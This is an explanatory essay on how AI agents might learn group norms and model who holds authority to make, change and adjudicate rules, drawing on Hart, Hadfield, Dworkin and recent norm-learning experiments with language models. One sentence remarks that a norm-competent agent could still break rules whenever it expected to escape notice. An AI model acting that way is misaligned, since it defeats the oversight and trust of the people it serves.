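# How an agent can model who has authority to make, change and adjudicate rules

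## Rules of conduct and rules about rules

Every lasting group has norms, which are standards of conduct that members tend to criticise or punish each other for breaking. Norms differ between groups and change over time, so a newcomer has to work out which ones hold and how they are likely to change. In most groups, some person or body also has the power to make rules, change them or settle disputes about them. Legal philosophers, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked how much a newcomer needs to know about these authorities, and how much it could learn about the norms by watching what members do and what they punish.

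Suppose a woman moves into a housing cooperative. For two months she hears no music, drilling or parties after ten at night. Once, a man on the second floor runs his washing machine at a quarter past ten, and two neighbours complain to him on the stairs. Then the cooperative's board posts a notice by the letterboxes saying that quiet hours will begin at eleven from the first of the month. She would like to practise the cello until half past ten and wonders whether anyone will object.

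Her two months of observation suggest that the answer is yes, but they all predate the notice, and how much the notice matters depends on facts that aren't in it. The board may have the power to set quiet hours, but if only the general meeting of members has that power, the notice is a proposal or a mistake. Even if the board formally has the power, the neighbours may ignore it. And if somebody complains, someone will have to decide whether a cello counts as noise, and the neighbours may or may not drop the matter afterwards.

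Suppose the chance of a complaint at half past ten is 80 per cent if the neighbours still go by the old hour and 10 per cent if they go by the new one. If v is the probability that they treat the notice as having moved the hour, her overall chance of a complaint is 0.8 × (1 − v) + 0.1 × v, which is 17 per cent when v is 0.9 and 59 per cent when v is 0.3. Two months of listening could give her something like the 80 per cent, but not v. To estimate v, she needs to know what happened after earlier notices, what the neighbours think of the board, or what the cooperative's statutes allow the board to do.

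The complaints on the stairs were sanctions, meaning costs imposed for a breach, which can range from criticism to a fine or exclusion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a rule that requires or forbids conduct, such as quiet after ten, a *primary rule*. He called a rule about rules a *secondary rule*. If the board is allowed to change the hour, the rule that allows it is a secondary rule. The cooperative's normative system consists of its norms and whatever makes, changes, interprets and enforces them.

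### A society without officials

Hart drew this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued against the theory that law consists of a sovereign's orders backed by threats. That theory does not account well for rules that give people powers, such as the law on how to make a will, which does not order anyone to make one. In the fifth chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart imagines a society without such rules to show what they are for. It has no legislature, courts or officials, and the only means of social control is the members' shared attitude to their own standard ways of behaving. They have rules against violence, theft and deception, and various duties to contribute to the common life. Most of them accept the rules. A minority conforms only from fear of social pressure, and it must stay a minority for that pressure to be strong enough. Hart thought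 that people could live well like this only in a small community with close ties of kinship and belief and a stable environment. Anywhere else, he thought, such a system of rules would have three defects.

One defect of having only rules of conduct is uncertainty. The rules are separate standards with nothing in common except that the group accepts them, much like rules of etiquette. If two members disagree about whether a rule exists or how far it reaches, they have no text to consult and nobody whose word settles it. The remedy is a *rule of recognition*, the test that a system's officials accept for deciding which rules are valid in it. In its simplest form, the test may be whether a rule appears on a list carved on a public monument. Hart considers writing the rules down useful, but for him the crucial step is that people accept the inscription as the proper way to settle doubts about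 what the rules are. Developed legal systems use more general criteria, such as enactment by a certain body, long customary practice or a relation to past judicial decisions, and rank them in case they conflict, so that statute prevails over custom.

The rules are also static, in that nobody in the imagined society can change one on purpose. They change only slowly, as optional conduct becomes habitual and then obligatory, or as people come to tolerate a breach they once treated severely and eventually stop noticing it. In the extreme case, individuals could not even release one another from a duty. *Rules of change* give someone the power to add, amend or repeal rules. Hart saw private arrangements as related, because people who sign a contract or transfer property alter their own rights and duties, and he found it illuminating to think of them as exercising limited legislative powers.

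The remaining defect is the inefficiency of diffuse social pressure. People who agree on a rule may still dispute whether someone broke it, and in all but the smallest societies such disputes continue indefinitely if nobody has the power to settle them. A *rule of adjudication* gives someone that power. Hart distinguishes the lack of a judge from the lack of an agency to carry out punishments, and he thinks the first is much more serious because many societies remedied it long before the second. In Roman law, for example, until the later empire, a creditor who won his case but still wasn't paid had to seize the debtor or the debtor's property himself.

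These remedies depend on one another. If the cooperative's board may change the quiet hours, then any test of which house rules are valid has to refer to the board's decisions. Whoever has the power to rule on complaints also tells people, through each ruling, what the rule is. Hart calls this an imperfect form of recognition because people have to infer the general rule from particular judgments. That inference can be unreliable because it depends on the interpreter's skill and the judges' consistency. A newcomer who learns the rules from past rulings has to make the same inference.

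A newcomer who knew the rules of change could identify enacted rules without a rule of recognition, by tracing each one back to its enactment and accepting it if the right body enacted it in the right way. According to Pomona College's lecture notes on Hart, this works for every source of law on Hart's list except custom, which nobody enacted. The ten o'clock rule may be a custom of this sort. If so, the woman with the cello could read all the board minutes since the building opened without finding it, and her neighbours would still complain if she broke it.

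Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, treats the passage as a fable that shows how the parts of a legal system fit together, whether or not any real system arose that way. Hart concedes in his notes that few societies have lacked legislators, judges and organised sanctions altogether. On one reading that Gardner offers, the members of the society in the fable only have to believe that secondary rules would help them, and they may be disappointed. Later in the book, Hart warns that despite the gains, the holders of centralised power may use it to oppress people whose support they no longer need.

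Critics have also complained that Hart uses "secondary" in more than one sense, sometimes for rules that confer powers and sometimes for rules about other rules. Fabra (2016) explains in *Hart on Primary and Secondary Rules* that a rule can fit one sense without the other, because it can impose a duty to apply other rules, or confer a power without dealing with any further rule. The second sense is the useful one for predicting how norms will change, so "secondary" means "about other rules" from here on.

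### Accepting a rule and predicting it

The members of Hart's imagined society mostly accept their rules, which means they take what he calls the *internal point of view*. They treat a rule as a standard for judging conduct, including their own, so they see a breach as a reason for criticism and not only as a sign that criticism will follow. Hart contrasts this with an observer who watches a traffic signal until he knows that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. The observer treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain. His description in terms of signs and probabilities leaves out that drivers treat the red light as a signal to stop and a reason for stopping.

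Hart grants that an outside observer who sees only conduct and sanctions can learn to predict hostile reactions "with a fair measure of success", and might use the knowledge to live in the group without unpleasant consequences. His objection is that this observer cannot describe the members' life in terms of rules and obligations. The objection is about understanding, and it gives no reason to think that the observer predicts worse, at least while the rules do not change. Hart also allows for an observer who accepts none of the rules but records that the members accept them and regard their own reactions as justified. The woman with the cello needs to know only what this second observer knows, so she can think the board absurd as long as she knows whether her neighbours follow it.

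Acceptance is hard to see from outside, however. In the next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart remarks that courts and others show their acceptance of a rule of recognition by using it, even when they leave it unstated. Conduct also doesn't show how many people accept a rule. On Fabra's reading of Hart, men may bare their heads in church because most of the congregation holds it proper, or because the priest alone does and gives bad looks to those who forget, while the rest go along. A visitor who saw only the bare heads could not tell which explanation was right, though he would find out if the priest changed his mind.

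### Norms as a moving target

An AI agent acting on people's behalf may handle a firm's purchases, moderate a forum or answer tenants' complaints, and each setting has norms that its developers never saw. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that norms are the equilibrium outcome of a dynamic system of behaviour, not data that developers can extract once and store. Roughly, a norm lasts as long as people expect one another to approve and punish the same things, and it changes when those expectations change. Her example of how fast this can happen is mask wearing during the Covid pandemic. She therefore thinks developers prepare their systems in the wrong way when they ask people which of two answers is better and train a model on the replies, or when they write principles into a "constitution" and train the model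 to follow it.

A listener at Hadfield's talk asked whether each person carries a model of the shared norms in their head, which training could extract. Hadfield agreed, but said people keep that model current by watching others and following what institutions do. An AI with a stored copy would still need "sensors" to detect what people and institutions are doing now.

Another weakness of fixed texts is that people write them in general terms so that they can survive change. If a constitution guarantees due process, somebody still has to decide what process is due. New activities raise the same difficulty even where there is no text. In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025), Hadfield gives the example of a group that disapproves of anyone who sits under a tree while the others work. A former bow maker now spends his time supervising apprentices who make the bows. Past sanctions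 against idlers do not determine whether he is idle, so the group has to classify the new activity. Hadfield sees elders, councils, legislatures and juries as successive means of doing so.

She thinks an AI needs *normative competence* instead of a list. This is the ability to read a group's norms and sanctions, predict them and adjust to them. She told her audience that any of them, dropped into any human community at any time, could work out what was acceptable there by observing. An agent with this competence could still break a rule whenever it expected to escape notice, because the competence consists only of predicting norms and sanctions and adjusting to them.

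This is a persuasive argument against the fixed list, but it does not show that an agent must model institutions. An agent that watched conduct and sanctions and revised its predictions every day would also avoid the objection to stored data, and it might never represent a board or a court. Hadfield goes further and claims that normative competence means learning the institutions and processes, because these generalise across contexts in a way that single norms do not. But she uses "institution" very broadly, to include talk around a fire once it settles into a predictable pattern. By that definition, almost any successful predictor has learned an institution in some sense. The claim is more interesting, and easier to refute, if limited to identifiable people, bodies or texts whose rulings a group's members actually follow.

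### Two agents at the letterboxes

Suppose two artificial agents have to predict what will happen at half past ten. One is a *first-order learner*, which predicts norms from conduct and sanctions and has no separate representation of institutions. It can still learn from notices. If three earlier notices went up by the letterboxes and conduct changed within a week each time, it may well take a fourth as a sign of change, much as Hart's observer takes the red light. It will struggle when a notice looks the same but the authority behind it differs. The notice might come from one annoyed tenant, or from a board that has only ever ruled on noise and is now ruling on bicycles.

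The other agent has an *authority model*, a representation of who can make, change or adjudicate which rules, and how reliably others follow them. For the cooperative, it might include that the board can move the quiet hours by posting a notice, that the members' meeting can overrule the board, that the caretaker settles complaints, and that the neighbours heed the board on noise but not on bicycles. An agent with this model can estimate v for a kind of notice it has never seen. But if it took the model from the statutes, and the neighbours stopped reading notices years ago, its estimate can be badly wrong and the first-order learner will do better.

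Three claims in favour of authority models need separate evidence. The weakest is that an authority model *helps* an agent predict norms more accurately from the same observations, or reach the same accuracy sooner. The advantage should be largest just after a rule changes and shrink as new conduct and sanctions accumulate. A much stronger claim is that an authority model is *necessary*, so that no first-order learner could do as well however long it watched. A single first-order learner that did as well through rule changes and disputed cases would refute this. The third claim is that the model must be *explicit*, meaning that designers must build it in as a distinct component or write a prompt that directs the agent's attention to institutions. A general learner might instead develop an authority model by itself and store it in a form that nobody designed.

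When Patel asked Hadfield whether normative infrastructure, her term for these shared institutions, is necessary for alignment or merely sufficient, she answered that any group of agents that gain from exchange and specialisation, including artificial ones, will need rules. She sees no reason why such agents would not invent institutions to classify conduct and enforce those classifications. That may well be right, but it leaves open what each member has to represent. Many drivers, for example, keep to the correct side of the road without thinking about the transport ministry. Hadfield's laboratory has been comparing agents that have a "normative module", which directs their attention to institutions and to what others punish, with agents that lack one. She called it an open question whether agents need that special attention or can figure things out without it.

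## Predicting norms from conduct and sanctions alone

The case for a first-order learner is that whatever matters about an institution eventually shows up in what people do and what they punish. The woman with the cello wants to know whether anyone will complain, and complaints come from her neighbours, not from the board. If the neighbours follow the board, she will hear their conduct change after the notice. If they don't, she loses nothing by ignoring it. Watching the neighbours also covers customs that nobody enacted.

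### From one complaint to a forecast

A simple learner of this kind starts with a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each rule's probability by the chance of that observation if the rule were in force, then rescales the results to add up to one. To forecast a sanction, it averages the chance of a sanction under each rule, weighted by that rule's probability.

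Suppose an agent considers three possibilities for the cooperative: no noise after ten, no machines after ten, and no rule. It gives each a probability of one third. It assumes that a breach draws a complaint 80 per cent of the time and that any other late noise draws one 10 per cent of the time, because some neighbours are irritable. The complaint about the washing machine fits the first two possibilities equally well, so each rises to 47 per cent, while "no rule" falls to 6 per cent. The probability that playing the cello after ten will draw a complaint is then 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1, or 43 per cent.

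The evenings without music add a good deal of evidence. Suppose 98 per cent of evenings pass without late music if the group forbids all noise, and 90 per cent do otherwise. Sixty such evenings in a row are then more than 160 times as likely under the ban on noise as under either alternative. The probability of the ban rises above 99 per cent and the forecast to just under 80 per cent. But conduct is evidence of a norm only to the extent that people would otherwise have behaved differently. If nobody else in the building plays an instrument or owns a loud stereo, the evenings would have been silent under every candidate norm, and the forecast should stay at 43 per cent.

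Other learners replace the list with a classifier trained on examples of acts that did or did not draw a sanction. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built such agents at DeepMind in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent could see every sanction in the group but otherwise learned separately from the others. Its classifier sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motive led the agent to punish in accord with the group. Norms emerged among these agents without anyone announcing them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies for the finding that arbitrary rules can support coordination and enforcement, one of them a 2022 study by Raphael Köster and others.

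### A simulated orchard

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes experiments in which a newcomer watches three experienced agents and infers which of 68 possible rules they follow. The agents collect apples beside a river that gets dirty unless someone cleans it, and the apples grow back more slowly when it is dirty. The experienced agents follow five rules, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a duty on cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. For each possible rule, the newcomer works out how an agent that wants apples would act if that rule were the only one in force, and it raises the rule's probability when the others act that way. If an agent leaves a ripe apple alone in someone else's territory, that is evidence of a rule, because self-interest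 does not explain the restraint. Nobody sanctions anybody in these experiments, so the newcomer learns only from conduct.

The learning agent learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that adapt an agent's habits, without a model of the game, needed millions. By the end it was at least 95 per cent confident of 83 per cent of the rules in force. However, only 32 per cent of the rules it held with that confidence were real. Some of the spurious rules overlapped logically with others. Another forbade moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. The learning agent inferred this ban because no agent had moved under those conditions, but the cleaners had never let the river get that dirty.

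The newcomer also tended to conclude that the farmer had no duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The duty was real, but the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed. Public sanctions would help with both kinds of error. A reproach to the farmer would show that the duty existed, and if a move beside a filthy river drew no reproach, that would be evidence against the ban.

In a further experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out the experienced agents. Three learners, each assuming that some shared set of rules existed, converged on a common set, although many of the rules served no purpose. A group can apparently come to share norms with nobody in charge, like the society in Hart's fable, but the agents had more trouble keeping their norms when novices replaced those that died. The group kept a prohibition on eating too many apples even when agents lived only 50 steps, but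 forgot its obligations even when they lived 600. One likely reason is that only two agents held each role at a time, so a novice had only one colleague to learn from. A list by the river might have preserved the obligations if the agents had treated it as the authority on what the rules were.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

The newcomer in the orchard started with a list that included the true rules, an advantage that a newcomer to a real group lacks. Two 2026 experiments, both co-authored by Hadfield, test language models without that advantage.

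In NormGym, Li and colleagues put a newcomer into a small grid world representing one of ten places, such as a café, a bank or a library. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, while five to nine scripted agents go about theirs. One hidden norm applies to everybody. It may require them to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or sit in the area assigned to their shirt colour. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't retrieve the answer from its training. Agents can still make forbidden moves, but a red X marks the offender for one turn, and the newcomer loses points for its own violations.

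The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees the room, everyone's actions and any red marks, then chooses a move and writes down what it believes the norm is. It can look back at the last ten steps and at a running record of violations. At least one of the scripted agents breaks the norm so that the newcomer has violations to observe. Li and colleagues then freeze the newcomer's final belief and test it in new episodes, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes its errand without breaking the norm.

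The table gives the percentage of successful episodes in the room where the model had learned. Access norms govern where an agent may go, procedure norms govern how or when it may move, coordination norms govern how agents queue, and allocation norms govern who gets which seat, door or space.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
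| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm supplied | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent overall. Two reinforcement learners, which practised each norm for a million steps, scored 8.0 and 12.7 per cent. Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent in unfamiliar rooms, so most of what it learned did not depend on one floor plan. Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people and calculated a success rate of 88 per cent from the best performance on each of 25 norms. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person would do worse.

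The errands are easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol follows norms well enough once it has learned them, but it has difficulty learning them from other agents. The models' beliefs improved most after they were penalised themselves, less after they saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in another group. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but it gave up the belief only when it was penalised for a move of its own.

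A first-order learner that applied the calculation above would have dropped the belief much earlier. Every breach in NormGym draws a red X, so one unpunished breach of a candidate rule refutes it. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had assumed that only one breach in ten drew a penalty, 173 unpunished breaches in a row would have had a probability of about one in 80 million. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves. Its score on norms it had not seen rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, and it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

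### Silence as a sanction

A red X shows who broke a norm and when, but people who disapprove often just go quiet. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests a sanction of that kind. Three language models debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are established members, both copies of GPT-5-nano, who follow a style norm. The third, Gemma-3 4B, is a newcomer that would benefit from their reasoning. The 48 norms include adding a tick symbol, opening with the invented word "zorbax", and writing "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the members reply "No response." and withhold their reasoning. The newcomer can only watch at first and takes part more and more often over 50 questions.

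The newcomer learned almost none of the norms when it had only a memory of its last ten debates, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet made little difference to how well it followed the norms. Wynn and colleagues then added *normative modules*, which rewrite the newcomer's draft before the members see it. The Direct Edit module makes the draft resemble the members' messages without stating any rule. Infer + Edit derives a written rule from those messages before editing the draft. The Contrastive module compares accepted messages with refused ones, and the Theory of Mind module keeps an estimate of what each member thinks the norm is. Unlike the module that Hadfield described in her talk, none of the four directs attention to an institution.

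The modules helped, but how much depended heavily on the language model that ran them. With Gemma 4 31B, they followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time on average, against 35.8 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 34.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. They followed norms that required one local insertion most often, at 60.8 per cent, but followed those that required a word an exact number of times only 17.2 per cent of the time. Direct Edit had the highest average, at 61.4 per cent. Infer + Edit reached 63.3 per cent with Gemma but only 5.9 per cent with Qwen, which suggests that an error in the written rule carried over into every later message.

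Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms, but their comparison supports this less firmly than it seems to. The instructions for the memory-only newcomer only encourage it to find constructive ways of restarting the dialogue, while those for Infer + Edit state that the members follow some criterion and become unhelpful when someone breaks it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the hint that there is a norm to find.

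The modules also copied too much. In a second experiment, the members had personal habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star. The better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one community the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module wrote down a rule that required the bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The modules that took account of refusals copied somewhat less. Sanctions help because conduct alone does not show which regularities the members would enforce.

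Next, Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and gave the members habits such as opening with a sonnet, so that imitating them left less room for the answer. A newcomer that understood which behaviour earned it a reply would have skipped the sonnet. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. Preschool children do better, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite, because they copy pointless actions less when they lose something by it.

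NormGym gave a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and added an irrelevant habit to every scripted agent. The model kept its perfect score on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, it was a stronger model tested on norms it had already solved, and the red X showed exactly when a breach had occurred. The two results are compatible if a model's ability to separate norms from habits depends on how precisely a sanction identifies its cause.

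### Nobody in charge

Neither experiment includes an institution, so nobody announces the norm, changes it or rules on a disputed case. In NormGym the norm stays fixed for a whole episode and the program marks every breach, so the agents cannot disagree about what the rule is or whether someone broke it. Li and colleagues list norms that change as future work. The debating community likewise has one stable norm that every member already knows.

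Neither setting contains anything to which an agent could apply an authority model, so the low scores are not evidence that agents need one. They show that current language models make poor use of conduct and sanctions, which is a reason to build better first-order learners. High scores would not show that authority models are unnecessary either, because a model could learn all 50 norms and still not know how to respond to a notice.

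One comparison bears indirectly on institutions. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 per cent of episodes after 200 steps of watching and in 90.7 per cent when Li and colleagues supplied the norm. The model did much better when given the rule than when it relied on its own observations, but the researchers guaranteed that the rule they gave it was correct. In terms of the cooperative, they set v, the probability that the neighbours follow the notice, to one. A newcomer to a real group has no such guarantee, and a false announcement could leave it worse off than no announcement.

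### Norms as completed patterns

The most ambitious argument for doing without an authority model comes from a theory of human behaviour that Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) develop in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. The theory, first put forward in 2024, is that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person takes in the situation, retrieves relevant memories, and does what someone like them would do in a situation like this one. Rational calculation is one such pattern, which people learn in the communities that expect it of them.

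Leibo and colleagues define norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A *convention* is behaviour that people reproduce because there is a precedent for it. To make this precise, they imagine replacing a person's memories of one act with memories of a different act in the same situation. A person who is sensitive to convention would then become more likely to do the second act. A *sanction* is an expression of approval or disapproval that changes how likely people are to act in a certain way, including people who only hear about it. For example, someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved badly teaches the friend what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears the remark. Behaviour is *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it and that convention is widespread among people who are mostly strangers.

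If norms are patterns of sanctioning, then an agent that predicts the sanctions has predicted the norms. The board's notice matters only to the extent that it changes the pattern. The same mechanism can forecast sanctions from the notice, memories of earlier notices and remarks on the stairs, so a separate component for authorities looks redundant. Leibo and colleagues use their argument from simplicity against theories that assume people maximise a reward, but it applies equally to adding a module for institutions.

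They also distinguish *explicit norms*, which people can state and have to call to mind, from *implicit norms*, which have become habits through repetition. They think people usually follow the implicit norm when the two conflict, and that implicit norms change through repetition rather than argument. If they are right, neighbours who have long complained about noise after ten may go on doing so for a while after a notice that they accept in principle. A newcomer who knew their habits would then predict their behaviour in the first weeks after the notice better than one who knew only the statutes.

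The theory has less direct support for its account of newcomers. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that new members of a population will adopt its norms, and expect them to do so by observing sanctions. They model people as language models, but language models in NormGym learned little from seeing others sanctioned, while the human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both others' behaviour and their own mistakes. This difference does not refute the theory, because a NormGym episode lasts 200 steps, whereas people in the theory also absorb repeated experience into long-term memory. But it does make current language models doubtful evidence for how easily a pattern-completer picks up a group's norms.

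Even if the theory is right, it does not follow that an agent needs no authority model, because deference to an institution may itself be one of the patterns. Neighbours who have followed the board's earlier notices will probably follow the next one. To predict this reliably, a network has to respond differently depending on who posted the notice, what it concerns and whether residents have lately ignored others like it. An authority model contains the same information. The network would hold it in its memories and connection strengths, with no separate component for it. Pattern completion is therefore a reason to doubt that the model must be explicit, but an agent may still need some representation of authority to predict well.

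Leibo and colleagues distinguish between how informal and explicit norms change. Informal norms change when enough people change their behaviour together, since one person's deviation is a weak precedent. Explicit norms such as laws belong to institutions with established procedures for changing them, they write, citing Hart's secondary rules. They also cite evidence that the staggered legalisation of same-sex marriage in the United States shifted local attitudes, so governments can lead a change in norms as well as follow one. On the day a legislature passes a law, there are no precedents for the new conduct, but there are precedents for how people responded to earlier laws. Someone who forecasts from those is already using information about who can change the rules.

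Their thought experiment about memories suggests a test for whether an agent has an authority model. The test keeps all the agent's memories of noise and complaints and changes only the signature on the notice, from the board's to an annoyed tenant's. An agent that has seen tenants' notices fail before might pass by simple association. A harder version keeps the board's signature and adds a memory that last week the members' meeting took away the board's power over quiet hours. The agent has never seen the neighbours ignore a notice from the board, so it can't rely on a precedent of that kind. If it becomes less confident that the hour will move, it has combined a fact about the meeting's power with a fact about the board's, and it has an authority model whether or not anyone designed one. If its forecast stays the same, its earlier successes depended on the board keeping its powers.

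## What makes an institution authoritative for a group

If an agent becomes less sure of the new hour because the members' meeting has taken away the board's power, it assumes that the meeting had the authority to do so. The cooperative's statutes may give the meeting that authority, but something must give the statutes their force, and the explanation eventually has to end with what people do. Hart thought it ended with officials, who share a test for deciding which rules are valid. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast look instead to the people who do the punishing and to what they expect of one another. The two explanations often pick out the same institution, but they differ over what an authority model should record and what would cause the institution to lose its authority.

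### From a by-law to a practice

Hart's example is a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. It is valid because the council used the powers and followed the procedure set out in an order by the Minister of Health. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister to make it, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. No further enactment explains why whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The only explanation is that judges, ministers and councils use this as their test of what is law and criticise each other for departing from it. Hart called this test the rule of recognition. He thought it made no sense to call the test valid or invalid, because "valid" means that a rule passes it. He compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which could not be checked for accuracy because it was then the standard for all measurement in metres.

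Legislatures get their authority from laws, and those laws came from legislatures. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) explains that this leads to a regress unless there is a stopping point. Hart ends the regress with a rule that exists because people practise it. On the usual reading of Hart, which philosophers call the practice theory, a social rule exists when enough members of a group regularly act in a certain way and enough of them take the internal point of view towards that pattern. Such a rule can exist without authority from an earlier law, so the same explanation works for men taking off their hats indoors and for the foundation of a legal system.

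A newcomer rarely needs the whole chain. Officials identify some laws through other laws, as Kramer notes in *In Defense of Hart*, and reach the ultimate test only if they trace the chain to its end. The newcomer can check each link as a question of fact, such as whether the council followed the procedure. The top of the chain is harder to see because officials seldom put it into words. Campos (2025), in *The Inescapability of Law and the Duty of the Rule of Recognition*, gives the example of a will in Brazil. People who have two witnesses sign it are relying on the civil code, and on the constitution that empowered the legislature to pass the code, whether or not they think of either.

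An agent can also learn little about obedience from a chain of validity. Hart allowed that a rule can remain valid while people widely flout it, unless the rule of recognition provides that rules lapse through disuse. He held that a legal system exists only where people generally obey its valid rules, but that condition can still be met when people ignore one rule. So the board's notice could be valid even if v, the probability that the neighbours go by it, is low.

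The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro objected that a legal system must contain several rules of recognition, because officials at different levels have different jobs. Kramer replies that one set of standards can require different things of different people. Junior officials treat their superiors' findings about the law as binding. The officials at the top have nobody to defer to, but they rebuke or penalise juniors who fail to defer. In the cooperative, then, an agent should not simply average the caretaker's reading of the statutes with the board's, because if the caretaker defers to the board, the board's reading will decide the complaint about the cello.

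Philosophers also disagree about whether the rule of recognition imposes a duty on officials. Campos argues that it does, against writers such as Julie Dickson. Kramer thinks it both imposes a duty and confers a power. The duty stops officials from treating any norm they like as law, and the power makes their findings binding. The dispute matters to a predictor because officials who believe they have a duty will criticise a colleague who applies the wrong test for what counts as law, and such criticism is one of the few outward signs of what the test is.

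Criticism can mislead an observer about what is a rule, however, as the philosopher G. J. Warnock showed with a cricket example that Kaplan retells for baseball. Batters leave the plate after three strikes, and fielders move closer when a weak player is batting. Teammates and fans criticise anyone who departs from either pattern, so the practice theory seems to count both as rules, although there is apparently no rule about where the fielders stand. Kramer and Leslie Green have answered that there is such a rule, but it isn't one of the rules of baseball. That may rescue the theory, but the observer still sees the same criticism in both cases. The umpire can declare a batter out but has no say over whether the fielders move in, so an agent that knows what the umpire may rule on can tell the patterns apart more easily than one that records only the criticism.

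### Who counts as an official

Hart's solution looks circular. The rule of recognition exists because officials accept it, but a person seems to become an official only through legal rules. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, reports Shapiro's version of the puzzle, in which people need law to create legal institutions and legal institutions to create law. On Shapiro's reading, Hart answers that people don't need law to start, because they can create a social rule simply by engaging in a practice, even if none of them has authority yet.

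Shapiro thinks the escape fails because a rule is an abstract object and a practice consists of events, so a rule cannot be a practice. Adams replies that if people can create a rule by engaging in a practice, they can also make somebody an authority that way, whether or not the rule and the practice are the same thing. He also doubts that Hart held the practice theory, which identifies rules with practices. He reads the relevant passages as reminders that following a rule differs from merely behaving alike.

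This still leaves the question of whose practice counts. If "official" means the holder of a legal office, the account is still circular, but an observer can also identify officials by how people behave around them. Without having read the statutes, a newcomer to the cooperative may notice that people take their complaints to the caretaker, that he checks the board's minutes before he speaks, and that both sides usually drop the quarrel afterwards. Once she knows whose decisions settle things, she can work out what test those people share, and the test may lead her to further officials, such as a deputy who has not yet had to decide anything. Officials and rules still depend on each other, much as a currency depends on shops accepting it and shops accept it because it is the currency. This is not a problem while everyone's conduct identifies the same officials, but after a revolution it may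 no longer do so.

Hart's account also requires officials to actually share a test, because otherwise they would give the public contradictory instructions. For *H.L.A. Hart's secondary rules* (2018), Howarth and Stark interviewed thirty serving and retired British officials, including senior civil servants, senior military officers, chief constables and local authority chief executives, but no judges. Such officials put political decisions into effect for citizens and apply public law every day without a court's involvement. Howarth and Stark concluded that Hart's claim might well be an inaccurate and incomplete description of the modern British constitution. A pilot study of this size cannot establish that, and judges may agree among themselves more than other officials do. But the study is a reason for an agent that joins a large organisation to allow for more than one test and to keep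 track of which officials use which.

### The heir who poisoned his grandfather

Ronald Dworkin attacked the rule of recognition on different grounds in a 1967 essay, which he later included in *Taking Rights Seriously*. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Francis Palmer had left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who poisoned him for fear that he would change his will. The will met the statutory requirements, and the statute made no exception for murderers, so a dissenting judge would have let Elmer inherit. The majority refused, relying on the maxim that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

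Dworkin argued that this maxim works differently from a rule. The rule about how many witnesses a will needs either applies to a will or does not. Other considerations can outweigh a principle, but it remains a principle of the law. For example, someone who occupies another person's land for long enough may come to own it, and so profit from the trespass. The judges in *Riggs* nevertheless treated the principle as binding. No legislature had enacted it, and Dworkin traced its standing to a sense of appropriateness that the legal profession and the public had developed over time. If he is right, a test of origins, like the one that validates the Oxfordshire by-law, cannot identify everything that judges have to apply.

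One reply is that the principle did have a suitable origin. The majority in *Riggs* cited earlier decisions, and officials may share a test that admits principles that courts have long relied on. Dworkin thought that no formula could determine how much support a principle needs, or how much weight it then has. This is a good objection to anyone who expects the rule of recognition to be precise, but Hart never claimed that it settles every case. In a postscript published after his death, he added that officials can accept a test with moral content, so a law's validity may depend partly on whether it respects certain principles.

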